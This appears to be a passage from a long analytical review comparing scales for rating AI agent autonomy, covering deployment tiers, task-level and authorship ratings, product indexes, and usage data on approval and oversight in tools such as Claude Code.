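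Each tier depends on what the agent does and on who or what takes over when it can't continue:

| Tier | What the agent does | Who or what takes over | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests, but cannot act | Nobody needs to, as a person is doing the task | Drafts a summary that an analyst publishes |
| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts | The person, throughout | Drafts one email to a client |
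| T2 | Does a task of several steps, with a person approving every material action | The person, throughout | Fills in a loan application, pausing before each entry |
| T3 | Does the whole task, asking for help when uncertain or when a defined hazard arises | The person, after a handoff | Closes low-scoring trading alerts and escalates unfamiliar ones |
| T4 | Acts within strict limits without approval at the time | The system, by entering a tested safe state | Approves or declines card payments in milliseconds |

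A deployment has the status U, for "unprofiled", when nobody has specified the agent's limits or what happens when it fails. A firm that finds such a deployment has to fix it, suspend it or document that it accepts a high risk.

The card-payment example shows a weakness in ExxonMobil's upper bound. A model that only scores payments for signs of fraud would probably be C1, which limits it to A1, where a person starts every task. Yet banks let such systems act alone, because the task is narrow and fixed rules limit what the system can do. *Separating Capability from Permission* says that a less capable system may get more freedom within a tightly constrained scope, but the paper's upper bound applies however narrow the scope is.

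For Hsu and colleagues, a tier is only part of a deployment's description. The full profile also states the business setting, the permitted and prohibited actions, and the controls around the agent. In one of their examples, a bank runs an agent at T2 to sort out payments that have gone wrong. The agent may read records, analyse them, draft messages and write internal notes, but may not move money or contact customers. When the vendor releases a new version of the model, the bank suspends the profile until it has retested the agent.

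### When approval becomes a reflex

A bank whose software requires approval can claim T2 only if the approval log shows that reviewers take time over decisions, sometimes edit what the agent proposes and sometimes reject it. If they consistently approve by reflex, the deployment counts as T3, whatever its settings. Under SAE International's scale for cars, by contrast, a Level 3 feature stays at Level 3 even if the driver falls asleep.

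ExxonMobil's scale doesn't have this rule either. Its allowed level records what the company has authorised, so a system stays at A3 even if its supervisor stops paying attention and the company no longer meets its own conditions. A tier in the financial proposal is closer to a description of what people actually do. An organisation could usefully record both, since a difference between the two would show that its supervision wasn't working.

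The rule could move many deployments up a tier. Few of the testers in Anthropic's experiment refused a dangerous command. If a bank's reviewers did no better, the bank could hardly claim that a person was checking every material action.

However, approval logs are ambiguous. A reviewer who approves 99% of proposals within a few seconds may be inattentive, or the agent may be reliable and the decisions easy. Hsu and colleagues therefore suggest that the bank also test reviewers by occasionally inserting a materially wrong proposal, which it blocks before it can take effect. If reviewers catch 10 of 40 such proposals, the bank knows that they miss three-quarters of such errors, which it could not have learned from the ordinary log.

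The paper doesn't say how many errors reviewers may miss before a deployment loses T2. It leaves open which patterns in a log indicate a careful review, how the standard should differ between fields, and whether these tests predict how people respond to unusual cases in real work. It also says staff need protection from employers who might use the results to punish them.

Rating such a deployment T3 may even be too generous. A T3 agent is supposed to ask for help when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. An agent designed for T2 may have no such triggers, because its designers expected a person to check everything. Once the reviewers stop reading, nobody checks the work, and an agent without them won't call for help. Unless the bank adds those triggers, U seems more accurate than T3.

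The case for the rule rests on research into how people supervise machines, including studies of drivers asked to take back control of a car. It gives good reason to expect reviewers of a competent agent to become slow and inattentive, but nobody has yet published a test of the tiers on a set of real deployments. The plan's first milestone is for two institutions to describe the same deployment in the same words.

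### Liability and the choice to deploy

Levels could also help courts decide who is liable when an agent causes harm. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface, proposes five levels for this purpose. It draws on British law for self-driving vehicles, which moves responsibility from the person in the car to the company behind the technology when the vehicle drives itself.

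An agent's level depends on how general its functions are, who decides when and how it acts, and which tools and environments it can reach. Liability would fall mainly on the user at levels 1 to 3 and shift towards the developer at levels 4 and 5. (The brief's summary puts the start of that shift at level 3, so the treatment of level 3 agents is unclear.)

Interface assigns the autonomy level to the agent, even though the organisation using the agent often decides how much control to keep and which tools to connect. Suppose a developer sells a coding agent that asks for approval before every command, and a company turns the approvals off, leaving the agent under little human control. If less control meant less liability, the company would have reduced its own liability by removing the developer's safeguard.

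The brief warns that users might deploy very autonomous agents carelessly if they expected to escape liability, and argues that they should keep a duty of care when they choose and oversee an agent. But it distinguishes only developers and users, with no separate category for an employer that configures an agent for its staff. When an employer has done this, a rating of the deployment would be more useful to a court because it would record who turned the approvals off and what reasons they gave.

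### Singapore's official guidance

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) is guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations that deploy agents. It says an agent's autonomy depends mainly on its instructions and on how much people are involved. An organisation can therefore lower an agent's autonomy by giving it a detailed procedure to follow, without changing the model.

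The guidance describes four degrees of human involvement, adapted from Feng, McDonald and Zhang's five user roles. It merges the collaborator and the consultant into one degree, at which a person can either take over the work or pause the agent and request a change. This avoids some borderline cases, but it doesn't distinguish users who can edit the work from users who can only comment on it.

These degrees don't determine an overall rating. IMDA asks organisations to assess the risk of each use case, and lists five factors that affect how severe the harm could be and five that affect how likely it is. Autonomy affects likelihood, because an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. The factors affecting severity include the agent's access to sensitive data and whether anyone can reverse its actions. IMDA gives no formula for combining the factors. In the first edition, from January,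 it leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and holds the organisation accountable for what its agents do.

The May edition adds a case study of Dayos, a company that automates business software. Dayos uses an agent to handle its own IT requests, and scored each type of request by the severity of a possible mistake, whether the action could be undone and whether a person could realistically review each step. The scores produced three tiers:

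- **Tier 1 (60% of requests):** The agent handles simple matters such as password resets. It proposes a solution to the employee who asked, and no engineer is involved, but a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks.
- **Tier 2 (30%):** The agent diagnoses problems such as failed connections between systems and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve.
- **Tier 3 (10%):** The agent does not touch security changes, permissions or the release of new software to live systems.

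Dayos thus authorises three levels of autonomy within a single deployment. If it reported only the highest, readers might think the agent resolves security problems alone. If it reported only the lowest, they would not learn that the agent handles most requests without an engineer.

IMDA also advises organisations to monitor how often people override an agent and how quickly they respond to its requests. This evidence is similar to the financial proposal's approval logs, but IMDA recommends using it to improve supervision, not to reclassify the deployment.

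### The case for rating the deployment

The best reason to rate deployments is that much of an agent's risk depends on where it works. ExxonMobil's oilfield adviser is less capable than the company's data-repair system and has a lower allowed level, but mostly for reasons other than capability. If the company used a similar adviser to plan office supplies, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, it could reasonably authorise a higher level.

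A deployment rating can also change as an organisation gains experience. Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary of the Singapore guidance, describes how GovTech, the government's technology agency, introduced coding assistants. GovTech began with its own employees and low-risk systems, and did not allow external tools. This limited the possible damage while the agency built central logging and tested its safeguards against attacks. The assistants could do more than GovTech allowed, so a capability rating would not have reflected these precautions.

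A deployment has an owner. Under the financial proposal, a named person signs each profile. That person can restrict the agent's access, restore an approval step or shut the agent down. A model's developer usually can't do these things inside a customer's business, and may not know that the customer has connected the model to a payment system.

### What a deployment rating costs

This dependence on local conditions also makes the ratings hard to transfer. Another oil company that bought ExxonMobil's data-repair system could start from its C4 rating but not its A3 rating, which depends on ExxonMobil's ability to reverse repairs, the people who supervise them and how much risk the company accepts. The buyer would have to do its own review, which would be hard for a small firm without risk specialists.

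Hsu and colleagues propose an optional benchmark that would make different firms' agents comparable by running them in the same test environment. They accept that the results would be weaker evidence of how each agent behaves in its own firm, and they report the benchmark separately from the evidence about the real deployment.

Large organisations also have many deployments to rate. BNY, an American bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. For such cases, Hsu and colleagues suggest giving the platform its own profile, with a maximum tier that the platform's software enforces for every agent. Each agent's profile could then refer to the platform's controls, and the bank could generate the simplest profiles largely automatically. However, a breach of the platform's maximum would invalidate the profile of every agent that relied on it.

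The organisation choosing the level usually benefits from the deployment, which is a more serious problem. Dayos scored its own requests, sells the platform its agent runs on and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees by replacing its old ticketing system. Its tiers look sensible and its security exclusions are cautious, but the case study includes no outside check on the scores. ExxonMobil's trained risk advisers may be more detached than the team that built a system, but they work for the same company.

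Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that institutions and vendors have an incentive to classify their agents favourably. Their main safeguard is to treat claims without evidence as unprofiled. They also label each part of a profile by the strength of its evidence. At Level 1 the firm has only compiled its own documents and settings, at Level 2 it has tested the deployment, and at Level 3 an independent assessor has run the tests. The overall label is the lowest level among the four parts. If an assessor has verified the permitted actions but the bank has only documented its autonomy tier, the whole profile is Level 1.

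This prevents a firm from using strong evidence about one part to hide weak evidence about another. The assessor still depends partly on the firm, because only the deployment's own logs show whether approval is careful or reflexive. A bank that wants to keep its T2 rating therefore supplies the most important evidence for it. To reduce the bank's influence over the result, an assessor would need direct access to complete logs and would have to choose the planted errors without warning the reviewers.

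## Rating a task or a finished piece of work

When Dayos sorted its IT requests into three tiers, it gave different kinds of work different levels within one deployment. Some scales rate the work itself and leave out the agent and its setting. They rate either a type of task, by how much a person needs to contribute, or a finished result, by how much of it the AI did. (Wang and colleagues' scale also starts from tasks, but it measures their complexity in order to give a level to the agent.)

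### How much a task needs a person

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, propose the Human Agency Scale for tasks that people do at work. The researchers, who are at Stanford University, took their tasks from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. One task for credit analysts, for instance, is to study financial statements and judge the risk of lending. "Agency" here means human involvement, so the numbers run in the opposite direction from most autonomy scales:

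- **H1:** The agent does the whole task alone.
- **H2:** The agent needs a little human input to perform at its best.
- **H3:** The agent and the person are equal partners, and do better together than either would alone.
- **H4:** The agent can't complete the task successfully without human input.
- **H5:** The agent can't function unless a person is continuously involved.

An agent might be able to finish the credit analysis alone, but the task would still be H3 if the agent and an analyst produced a better result together than either could separately. The researchers don't treat higher levels as better. They suggest building fully autonomous agents for H1 tasks and agents that communicate well for H3 tasks.

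Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated 844 tasks. Each worker first talked about their job in a short spoken interview, then rated only tasks they confirmed they knew. Separately, 52 AI experts, at least two per task, rated how much human involvement the same tasks required with the technology of the time.

H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2%). Workers and experts chose the same level for only 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5% of tasks, and less for about a quarter. Editing was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5. The experts put 16 occupations mostly at H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

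Shao and colleagues call the workers' answers the "desired" level and expect the gap to cause friction as AI improves. But the survey asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much they wanted. A worker who would happily hand over a task but doesn't trust AI to do it well should therefore answer H4. Of the workers who expressed worries in the interviews, 45% mentioned the accuracy or reliability of AI, and 23% feared losing their jobs. Some of the gap may therefore be a disagreement about what AI can do. The experts didn't fully agree with each other on the levels either, scoring 0.511 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

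A task's level also depends on the AI available when someone rates it. The experts considered only two occupations, aerospace engineers and mathematicians, to be mostly H5. By early 2026, an AI agent had produced all the mathematics in a research paper. One paper doesn't refute a rating that covers many parts of a mathematician's job, but a rating like this should include the date it was made.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) later used the same scale to rate 249,834 conversations on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, each as a separate piece of work. A language model assigned the levels, putting 72% of the conversations at H4, which here means that the person leads and the AI assists, and 18.2% at H1 or H2. Among conversations about making slide decks, 58.7% were at H1 or H2, and in the other four out of ten or so the person was more involved. The researchers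 conclude that users largely create the level by how they work, so it isn't a fixed property of the task. If so, a single level for "making slide decks" is at best a typical value.

The percentages are approximate. The researchers checked the model's labels by hand on only ten conversations for each characteristic they studied. They also left out Anthropic's agent products, such as Claude Code, where people probably delegate more.

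*HAS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for teams of people and agents, also uses the same five levels, but to classify configurations. It turns each level into a group of settings, including the agent's prompt, when the agent contacts the person and which decisions the person makes. Testers can then run one task at all five levels and compare the results.

### Who did the mathematics

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, rate results after the work is done. (The first author, the mathematician Tony Feng, is not the Feng of the five user roles.) Their team at Google DeepMind built Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs, checks them and revises them. They propose three levels of autonomy for a mathematical result:

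| Level | Who supplied the mathematics | Example from Aletheia's work |
|---|---|---|
| H, primarily human | People supplied the core, and the AI's part was minor | A paper that adopted the AI's proof of a result its authors had already proved |
| C, collaboration | People and AI each contributed something essential | A paper for which the AI outlined a strategy and people worked out the proof |
| A, essentially autonomous | The AI supplied the core without essential human help | A paper on "eigenweights" |

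A separate number from 0 to 4 rates the result's significance. A level 0 result would suit a student exercise, a level 2 result could be published in a respectable research journal, and a level 4 result is a once-in-a-generation landmark. Without this rating, readers could mistake an easy result that an AI found alone for an important one.

The eigenweights paper is rated A2. Eigenweights are constants in a formula from arithmetic geometry. Feng and two colleagues had calculated some of them but didn't know a general method. When asked to calculate them for one family of mathematical groups, Aletheia returned a correct solution using techniques from a field unfamiliar to the three mathematicians. It then adapted its method to calculate them for two more families when asked. Feng and colleagues chose A because people contributed only the questions and the written explanation. They chose 2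 because they considered the result publishable, and had submitted it to a journal.

They were rating their own agent's work, and Feng is the paper's author. However, they published the prompts and outputs, with a "human-AI interaction card" that lists each request and its response, so a sceptic can look for hints in the prompts.

The rating doesn't account for who chose the problem. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on an openly released AI model, uses a five-level scale for AI's role in AI research. An agent that works independently towards goals set by people is at L4, and a system reaches L5 only if it also identifies the research objectives. By that standard, the eigenweights result would be L4, because a person asked all three questions.

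H and C are also hard to tell apart. Feng and colleagues rate a result H if talking to an AI led a mathematician to the key idea but the AI made no mathematical contribution of its own, even if the research wouldn't have happened without the conversation. Yet in parts of their C-rated example, the human authors kept only the AI's statements and found the proofs themselves. Presumably a precise statement counts as a contribution and a vague suggestion doesn't, but many cases will fall in between.

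### Labels on code changes

Software projects have a more practical reason to rate finished work. Volunteers who maintain open-source software receive proposed changes, called pull requests, from strangers, and may spend hours fixing one that an AI generated in ten minutes. Pwanson's *Using AI to Contribute to Open Source* describes a scale that VisiData, an open-source data tool, adopted in response in early 2026. Contributors rate each change from 0 to 10 by how much of the work people and AI each did. Pwanson rated his own blog post level 1 because he had asked a chatbot for ideas and a review.

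Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL), a US government research centre, adapted the scheme for its own software. Wohlgemuth reworded the levels in a code change titled *feat: Add Visidata AI level data model to ASPECT*, and added a rule for converting them to the laboratory's six levels of autonomy:

| VisiData level | Who did what | ORNL autonomy level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person wrote everything without AI | 0, manual |
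| 1 | A person wrote everything after asking AI for ideas | 0, manual |
| 2 | A person wrote the code, with small pieces from a machine | 1, machine-assisted |
| 3 | A person wrote the code, with longer or more complex pieces from a machine | 1, machine-assisted |
| 4 | A person wrote most of it, and a machine edited some files directly, such as tests | 2, human as primary |
| 5 | A machine wrote most of it, and a person reviewed and understood every line | 3, machine as primary |
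| 6 | A machine wrote most of it, and a person relied partly on its judgement | 3, machine as primary |
| 7 | A person specified what the code should do, and a machine wrote it | 4, human supervisor |
| 8 | A machine did nearly everything, and a person briefly checked and approved it | 4, human supervisor |
| 9 | A person started the machine and paid no further attention | 5, machine only |
| 10 | A machine made the change without anyone asking for it | 5, machine only |

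Up to level 4, the rating depends mostly on how much of the code a person wrote. From level 5 to level 8, it depends on how closely the person supervised and understood the work. Levels 9 and 10 differ in whether anyone asked for the change.

VisiData accepts changes at levels 0 to 8, but its maintainers are more sceptical of a level 8 change than of an equivalent one at level 2. Someone must also vouch that they have tested the level 8 change. At levels 9 and 10, only bots authorised by the project's owner may contribute. From level 4 upwards, contributors must name the model and its version. ORNL's ACORN project has a similar rule and also asks for the name of the person responsible.

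ORNL's conversion merges VisiData's levels 5 and 6, so the result doesn't show whether anyone has understood every line, which a maintainer may badly want to know. The conversion also changes what the level describes, because ORNL's documentation page *Autonomy* applies the six levels to a technology. If a programmer uses one coding agent for two changes, one at VisiData's level 2 and one at level 8, the conversion gives "machine-assisted" for the first and "human supervisor" for the second, but neither is the level of the agent.

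Other projects use simpler labels. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) examines 281 open-source policies on AI, a few of which have three levels, roughly from human-written to AI-generated. One project with such a policy, kornia, accepts that the boundary between "AI-assisted" and "AI-generated" is fuzzy and promises not to penalise contributors over it.

Some ladders that became popular with programmers in 2026 instead grade how a developer works. Osmani describes Steve Yegge's ladder as a measure of how "AI-native" someone is. Dan Shapiro's starts at "spicy autocomplete" and ends with a "dark factory", as Willison (2026) outlines in *The Five Levels*.

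### Why rate the work

People can document how a finished result was produced. An autonomy certificate would lapse when the developer changed the model, but the eigenweights result will still be Aletheia's work after Google DeepMind replaces the model behind it. The result's significance rating is less permanent, since mathematicians have found earlier solutions to several problems that AI was thought to have solved first.

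Such a discovery can also affect the autonomy rating, because the model may have learned the old proof in training and reproduced it without attribution. Feng and colleagues call this "subconscious plagiarism". They searched Aletheia's reasoning logs for signs that it had copied known solutions, but acknowledge that it could have learned them indirectly.

A different advantage of rating a type of task is that people can discuss the rating without naming a product. Credit analysts who have never used an agent can still explain which decisions need a person. A bank and its staff could agree to keep lending decisions at H4 before choosing a supplier, and wouldn't have to renegotiate if the bank later switched suppliers.

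Task ratings also preserve differences that a single level would hide. Nine contributors to the ZGCM-1 model rated AI's autonomy in each of their research tasks. Their ratings ranged from L2 to L4, and they saw more room for autonomy in operational tasks than in design. *ZGCM-1* therefore recommends describing autonomy task by task. Nine people rating their own project is weak evidence for the exact levels, but their ratings vary enough to make a single level for the whole project misleading.

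### What the agent will do next

The rating of a finished result is a poor guide to the agent's next attempt. In December 2025, Feng and colleagues gave Aletheia 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that were listed as open. It returned 212 possible solutions, of which experts could mark 200 as right or wrong. They found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct, but only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. Anyone who knew only the A-rated successes would have expected a much better record. The ratings of those successes also wouldn't show that newer models would do better on the same problems.

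A level 8 label on a code change means that a person approved it, but the same agent could submit its next change without approval. A bank deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know what the agent can access and what will stop it, and such a label includes neither.

A task rating only helps predict what the work will require. An employer can use an H2 rating to plan how much staff time a task will take, but the rating doesn't show whether a particular agent will ask for help when it should.

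### Missing and biased records

Ratings of finished work also depend on honest records. In mathematics, people have reasons to exaggerate the AI's role. Feng and colleagues point out that AI companies benefit from impressive results and mathematicians get more publicity if they credit AI. Some records are also incomplete. OpenAI acknowledged that people had guided its model on FirstProof, a set of ten research problems, but hadn't disclosed what the guidance was. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether the solutions belong at A or C.

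In software, the incentive is the opposite. A VisiData contributor who admits to level 8 can expect a more sceptical review, and so has a reason to claim level 2. Pwanson relies largely on good faith, although he will probably dismiss a change labelled 0 or 1 with telltale signs of AI writing.

Disclosure appears to be rare. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, searched public projects for pull requests that disclosed AI use between January and September 2026. The median share was 0.43% in quantum computing projects and 4.56% in other scientific projects. In their survey of the quantum software community, however, 715 of 917 people said they used AI for quantum tasks. The gap is much too large for the disclosures to be complete, even though people who use AI for some tasks may not use it in every pull request and the survey covered a wider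 group of people.

Some projects forbid labels that credit an AI. Hora and colleagues found that 48.8% of policies require contributors to disclose AI use, but that contributors to the Python library Requests are told to remove any tag that credits an AI as co-author. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined the instruction files that projects write for agents. Among files with rules for commit messages (the notes attached to code changes), 7.4% prohibit crediting the AI and 3.5% require it. A change without a label may therefore be entirely human work, or its author may have forgotten the label, hidden the AI's involvement or followed the project's rules.

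The project shap has Claude record its own contributions and classify each as "autonomous", "assisted" or "advised". This helps with forgetfulness, and a log of the agent's actions could show which lines it wrote. But VisiData's levels 5 and 6 differ in whether the contributor understood all of the code, and to find that out, a maintainer has to take the contributor's word or ask them to explain it.

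## Whether one product can have one level

Whether a product's level changes with its approval settings depends on the scale. Suppose a software company has an agent that fixes bugs. The agent reads a bug report, finds the faulty code, decides how to repair it, edits the files and runs tests. The company keeps the model and tools the same but uses the agent in three settings:

- **Step approval:** The agent asks an engineer before every edit and every command.
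- **Final review:** The agent works in a sandbox without asking anyone. An engineer reviews the finished fix before merging it (adding it to the company's main code).
- **Unattended:** Each new bug report starts the agent, which merges its own fix without review.

The table rates these settings by the user roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, the stars that Mitchell and colleagues give a program, and the two ratings from ExxonMobil's *Separating Capability from Permission*. The last column gives the lowest allowed level that would permit each setting.

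| Setting | User's role | Program control | Capability | Allowed autonomy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step approval | L1 or L4 | 4 stars | C4 | A3 |
| Final review | L4 | 4 stars | C4 | A3 |
| Unattended | L5 | 4 stars | C4 | A4 |

The stars and the capability level don't depend on who approves the work, so they are the same in all three settings. The rating is C4 because ExxonMobil's staff give advanced coding agents as an example of that level.

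The allowed level separates only the unattended agent from the others. A3 doesn't require approval if other safeguards limit the harm, and final review qualifies because the agent's work in the sandbox doesn't affect the main code until an engineer merges it. Authorising A3 therefore doesn't settle whether a company's engineers see every command or only the result.

The unattended agent is harder to classify. ExxonMobil's example of a reversible action is a coding agent committing changes to a source-control repository, which keeps earlier versions of the code. By that standard, the agent's merges are reversible too. A4 still seems right, because A3 requires supervision as well as reversibility, and nobody is supervising the agent. A4 would clearly be right if every merge went straight to customers, since restoring the old code wouldn't restore orders that a bad fix had deleted.

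Of the four criteria, only the user's role could separate all three settings, and only if step approval counts as L1.

### Placing the agent that asks every time

Step approval matches L1 in that the agent does nothing until the user approves. But an L1 user also plans the work, which this engineer has not done. The agent chose which code to suspect and how to repair it, as an L4 agent would. Yet it asks for approval even before inconsequential actions, such as listing the files in a folder.

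The five roles are hard to apply to coding agents because they tie planning to permission. On this scale, users stop approving routine steps as they hand over the planning, but coding agents let people do one without the other.

Which level to report depends on how the rating will be used. An autonomy certificate states a maximum level, so L4 is the safer choice for that purpose. A manager who wants to know how often the agent will interrupt an engineer would learn more from L1.

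Final review is awkward for a different reason: the engineer gets involved only after the agent has finished. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests, cites interviews in which Dhanorkar and colleagues identified four forms of oversight: control in advance, planning together, monitoring in real time and review afterwards. The five roles mostly describe what happens while the agent works, so the same review by the engineer could fit either of two levels. It fits L4 if merging is the agent's last step and the agent waits for permission to merge. If the agent's job ends when it hands over the fix, the engineer was only an observer while it worked, which suggests L5.

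The unattended agent is at L5 for the company's engineers, but they may not be its users. Its user could be a customer who reported a bug without knowing that an agent would read the report. If the agent writes back to ask what the customer was doing when the program crashed, it is consulting its user, and a strict assessor could rate it L3 even though nobody at the company would be any more involved.

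### Rating thirty products by user role

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the largest attempt to apply the user roles to real products. Kevin Feng, who co-wrote it, is also the first author of the five-role framework. The Index records 45 fields for each of 30 widely used agents, including the autonomy level.

Seven of the authors filled in the fields from public documents, websites, demonstrations and published papers. They created accounts to explore the products where they could, but did not test how the agents behaved. For platforms on which customers build their own agents, they assessed the most capable version a customer could easily configure. A second annotator checked every entry. The results are as of 31 December 2025, according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only 23% responded,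 and four of the 30 made substantive comments.

| Product or category | Levels | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants | L1–L3 | The agent does a set of actions, then waits for the next message |
| Browser agents | L4–L5 | Users have few ways to intervene once a task has started |
| Enterprise platforms, during design | L1–L2 | A person sets up triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI help |
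| Enterprise platforms, once deployed | L3–L5 | Events such as a new email start the agent |
| ChatGPT Agent | L2–L4 | The user could take over, but otherwise mainly approved sensitive steps |
| Claude Code | L1–L4 | The level depends on the mode |
| Perplexity Comet (browser agent) | L4–L5 | The agent proceeds alone after the request |
| HubSpot Breeze (enterprise platform) | L1–L3 in design, L5 with automatic triggers | Triggered agents can run without approval |

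Most of the entries are ranges, even though the method looks for one entry per product. Staufer and colleagues note that most agents operate at several levels. Their clearest example is a single chat product with ordinary chat at L1 and a "deep research" function at L3 to L5.

The category ranges are also only typical values. Claude Code and ChatGPT Agent both belong to the chat category but exceed its stated maximum of L3. Someone who knew only that a product was a chat assistant could easily underestimate what it does without asking.

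A Claude Code user changes the level by choosing a mode. ChatGPT Agent, by contrast, could switch from answering a question to acting on a website depending on what the user asked for. Staufer and colleagues warn that users of such interfaces may not anticipate which requests will lead to consequential actions. Publishing a product's range of levels wouldn't solve that problem, because users would still have to guess where in the range a request fell.

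For enterprise platforms, the two ranges describe different software. The design range covers an assistant that helps an employee build an agent, and the deployed range covers the agent itself, which may have a different user or no human user. Breeze requires approval for an agent's actions by default, but the customer can remove that requirement, and an agent that starts automatically can then work in the background without approval. Rating Breeze at level 3, the average of L1 and L5, would describe neither the assistant nor the agent.

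Even one mode can be hard to rate. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* page rates the product L1 in plan mode, which it compares to a simple chatbot, and L4 with automatic approval. But in plan mode the agent proposes a plan and the user can send it back for changes, as a user in the L3 consultant role would. With automatic approval, the agent still asks for clarification when needed, also typical of L3. A strict assessor could therefore rate both modes L3, although they differ greatly in what the agent may do without permission.

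The Index's entry requirement shows another problem with comparing products by level. An agent needed at least L2 autonomy to be included, but the Index rates ordinary ChatGPT at L1 to L2 and chat assistants in general starting at L1, so the requirement must apply to the top of a product's range. Staufer and colleagues also equate L2 with Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's intermediate level, at which a system does most tasks alone but needs input on critical decisions. That description fits L4 at least as well, so the required minimum depends on how one translates between the scales.

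Despite these problems, the Index is good evidence of which controls a company documents, and for some products that is most of what a buyer wants to know. It is weaker evidence of how people use the products, because one with an automatic mode gets the same range whether one customer in a hundred turns it on or nearly all do.

### What Claude Code's users choose

Usage data can fill some of that gap. Anthropic's February 2026 study found that full automatic approval in Claude Code roughly doubles by the time people have had 750 sessions. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

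A few percentage points per turn add up over a session. In Anthropic's later study of coding sessions, a typical session had about four turns. If interruptions were independent, a new user would interrupt at least once in about 19% of four-turn sessions (1 − 0.95⁴), and an experienced user in about 31% (1 − 0.91⁴). Real interruptions probably cluster in sessions that go badly, so the true shares may be lower.

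The February study explains the interruptions as a change in how people supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand and rarely need to stop the agent later, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Wu and colleagues propose a related hypothesis for future research, that developers review an agent's approval requests less closely when they watch its output and interrupt as needed. Another possible explanation for the interruptions is that experienced users give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

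The approval setting therefore describes the user's role poorly. A user who approves nothing in advance but watches the work and redirects it acts much like a consultant (L3). Rating sessions by their approval setting would make this user's agent look more autonomous than the agent of someone who accepts every approval prompt without reading it.

Some of the rise in automatic approval may also reflect who keeps using the product. The figure covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start, while more cautious people may have used the product less or stopped. The product also required manual approval by default at the time, so some new users may not have found the setting yet. Neither possibility supports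 giving the product a single level, because people with different preferences still use it at different levels.

The length of turns varies even more. Half last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest can exceed 45 minutes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Other organisations may not have had the same results, since these employees were using their own company's product, but the change shows that supervision can decline within a few months even when the product's name stays the same.

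In a footnote, Anthropic draws the general conclusion that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and attributes it to the deployment. The study supports this for one product, but its data come from a single company, most of the work is software engineering, and the sessions are interactive. Software is easier than most work to supervise from a distance, because people can test and compare the results before releasing them. A lawyer may have to redo much of an agent's research to check it, so they might not move from approval to monitoring as readily.

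In the bug-fixing example, data limited to interactive sessions is certain to include someone who uses step approval. It probably omits an unattended agent started by a bug report, because nobody is conversing with it. Anthropic explicitly excludes automated runs of this kind from its later study and acknowledges that non-interactive use is a substantial share of activity. Both studies of Claude Code therefore underrepresent its most autonomous uses.

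### Nearly a million separate actions

The February study also sampled 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public API, the interface that other companies use to build products on its models. A tool call is a single action, such as editing a file or sending a message. The sample includes thousands of customers' agents, including some that run without anyone watching.

Claude scored each call for autonomy from 1 (following explicit instructions) to 10 (operating independently), and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records for users who had asked for them averaged 3.2, sending meeting reminders 7.6, and automated checks on the health of computer systems 8.0. The customers were all using Anthropic's models, so a single level for "Claude" would hide most of this variation.

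Supervision also varied with the difficulty of the task. The classifier detected some human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. A company might supervise the same agent closely on small repairs and loosely on a large project, without anyone having decided to give it more autonomy on the large project.

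The API data have different weaknesses from the Claude Code data. Anthropic can't link calls into complete sessions, so it sees individual actions but not how they fit together. It also can't see the rest of a customer's system, so an agent that seems to work alone may have a person checking its results later, in a final review. But the classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none, so the 87% and 67% are upper estimates. The researchers also couldn't tell real work from tests.

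Sampling by tool call also gives more weight to agents that take many steps. If a coding agent makes 200 calls to fix a bug and another agent makes one call to book a table, the coding agent counts 200 times as much, although each has done one job. The sample is a reasonable guide to how much of the models' activity has certain properties, but it can't show what share of deployments are at a given level. The scores from 1 to 10 also don't correspond to the levels on any published scale.

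### When the default changes

Later data make a single level for Claude Code even harder to defend. Anthropic reported in its August 2026 announcement about automatic checks that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts. This measure differs from February's, so the two don't show a trend, but in both a large minority of sessions operated far from the manual default.

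By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically equivalent to allowing every command. With such a rule, the agent could write a program and run it without asking, even in manual mode. An assessor would therefore sometimes need to see the user's rules as well as the mode.

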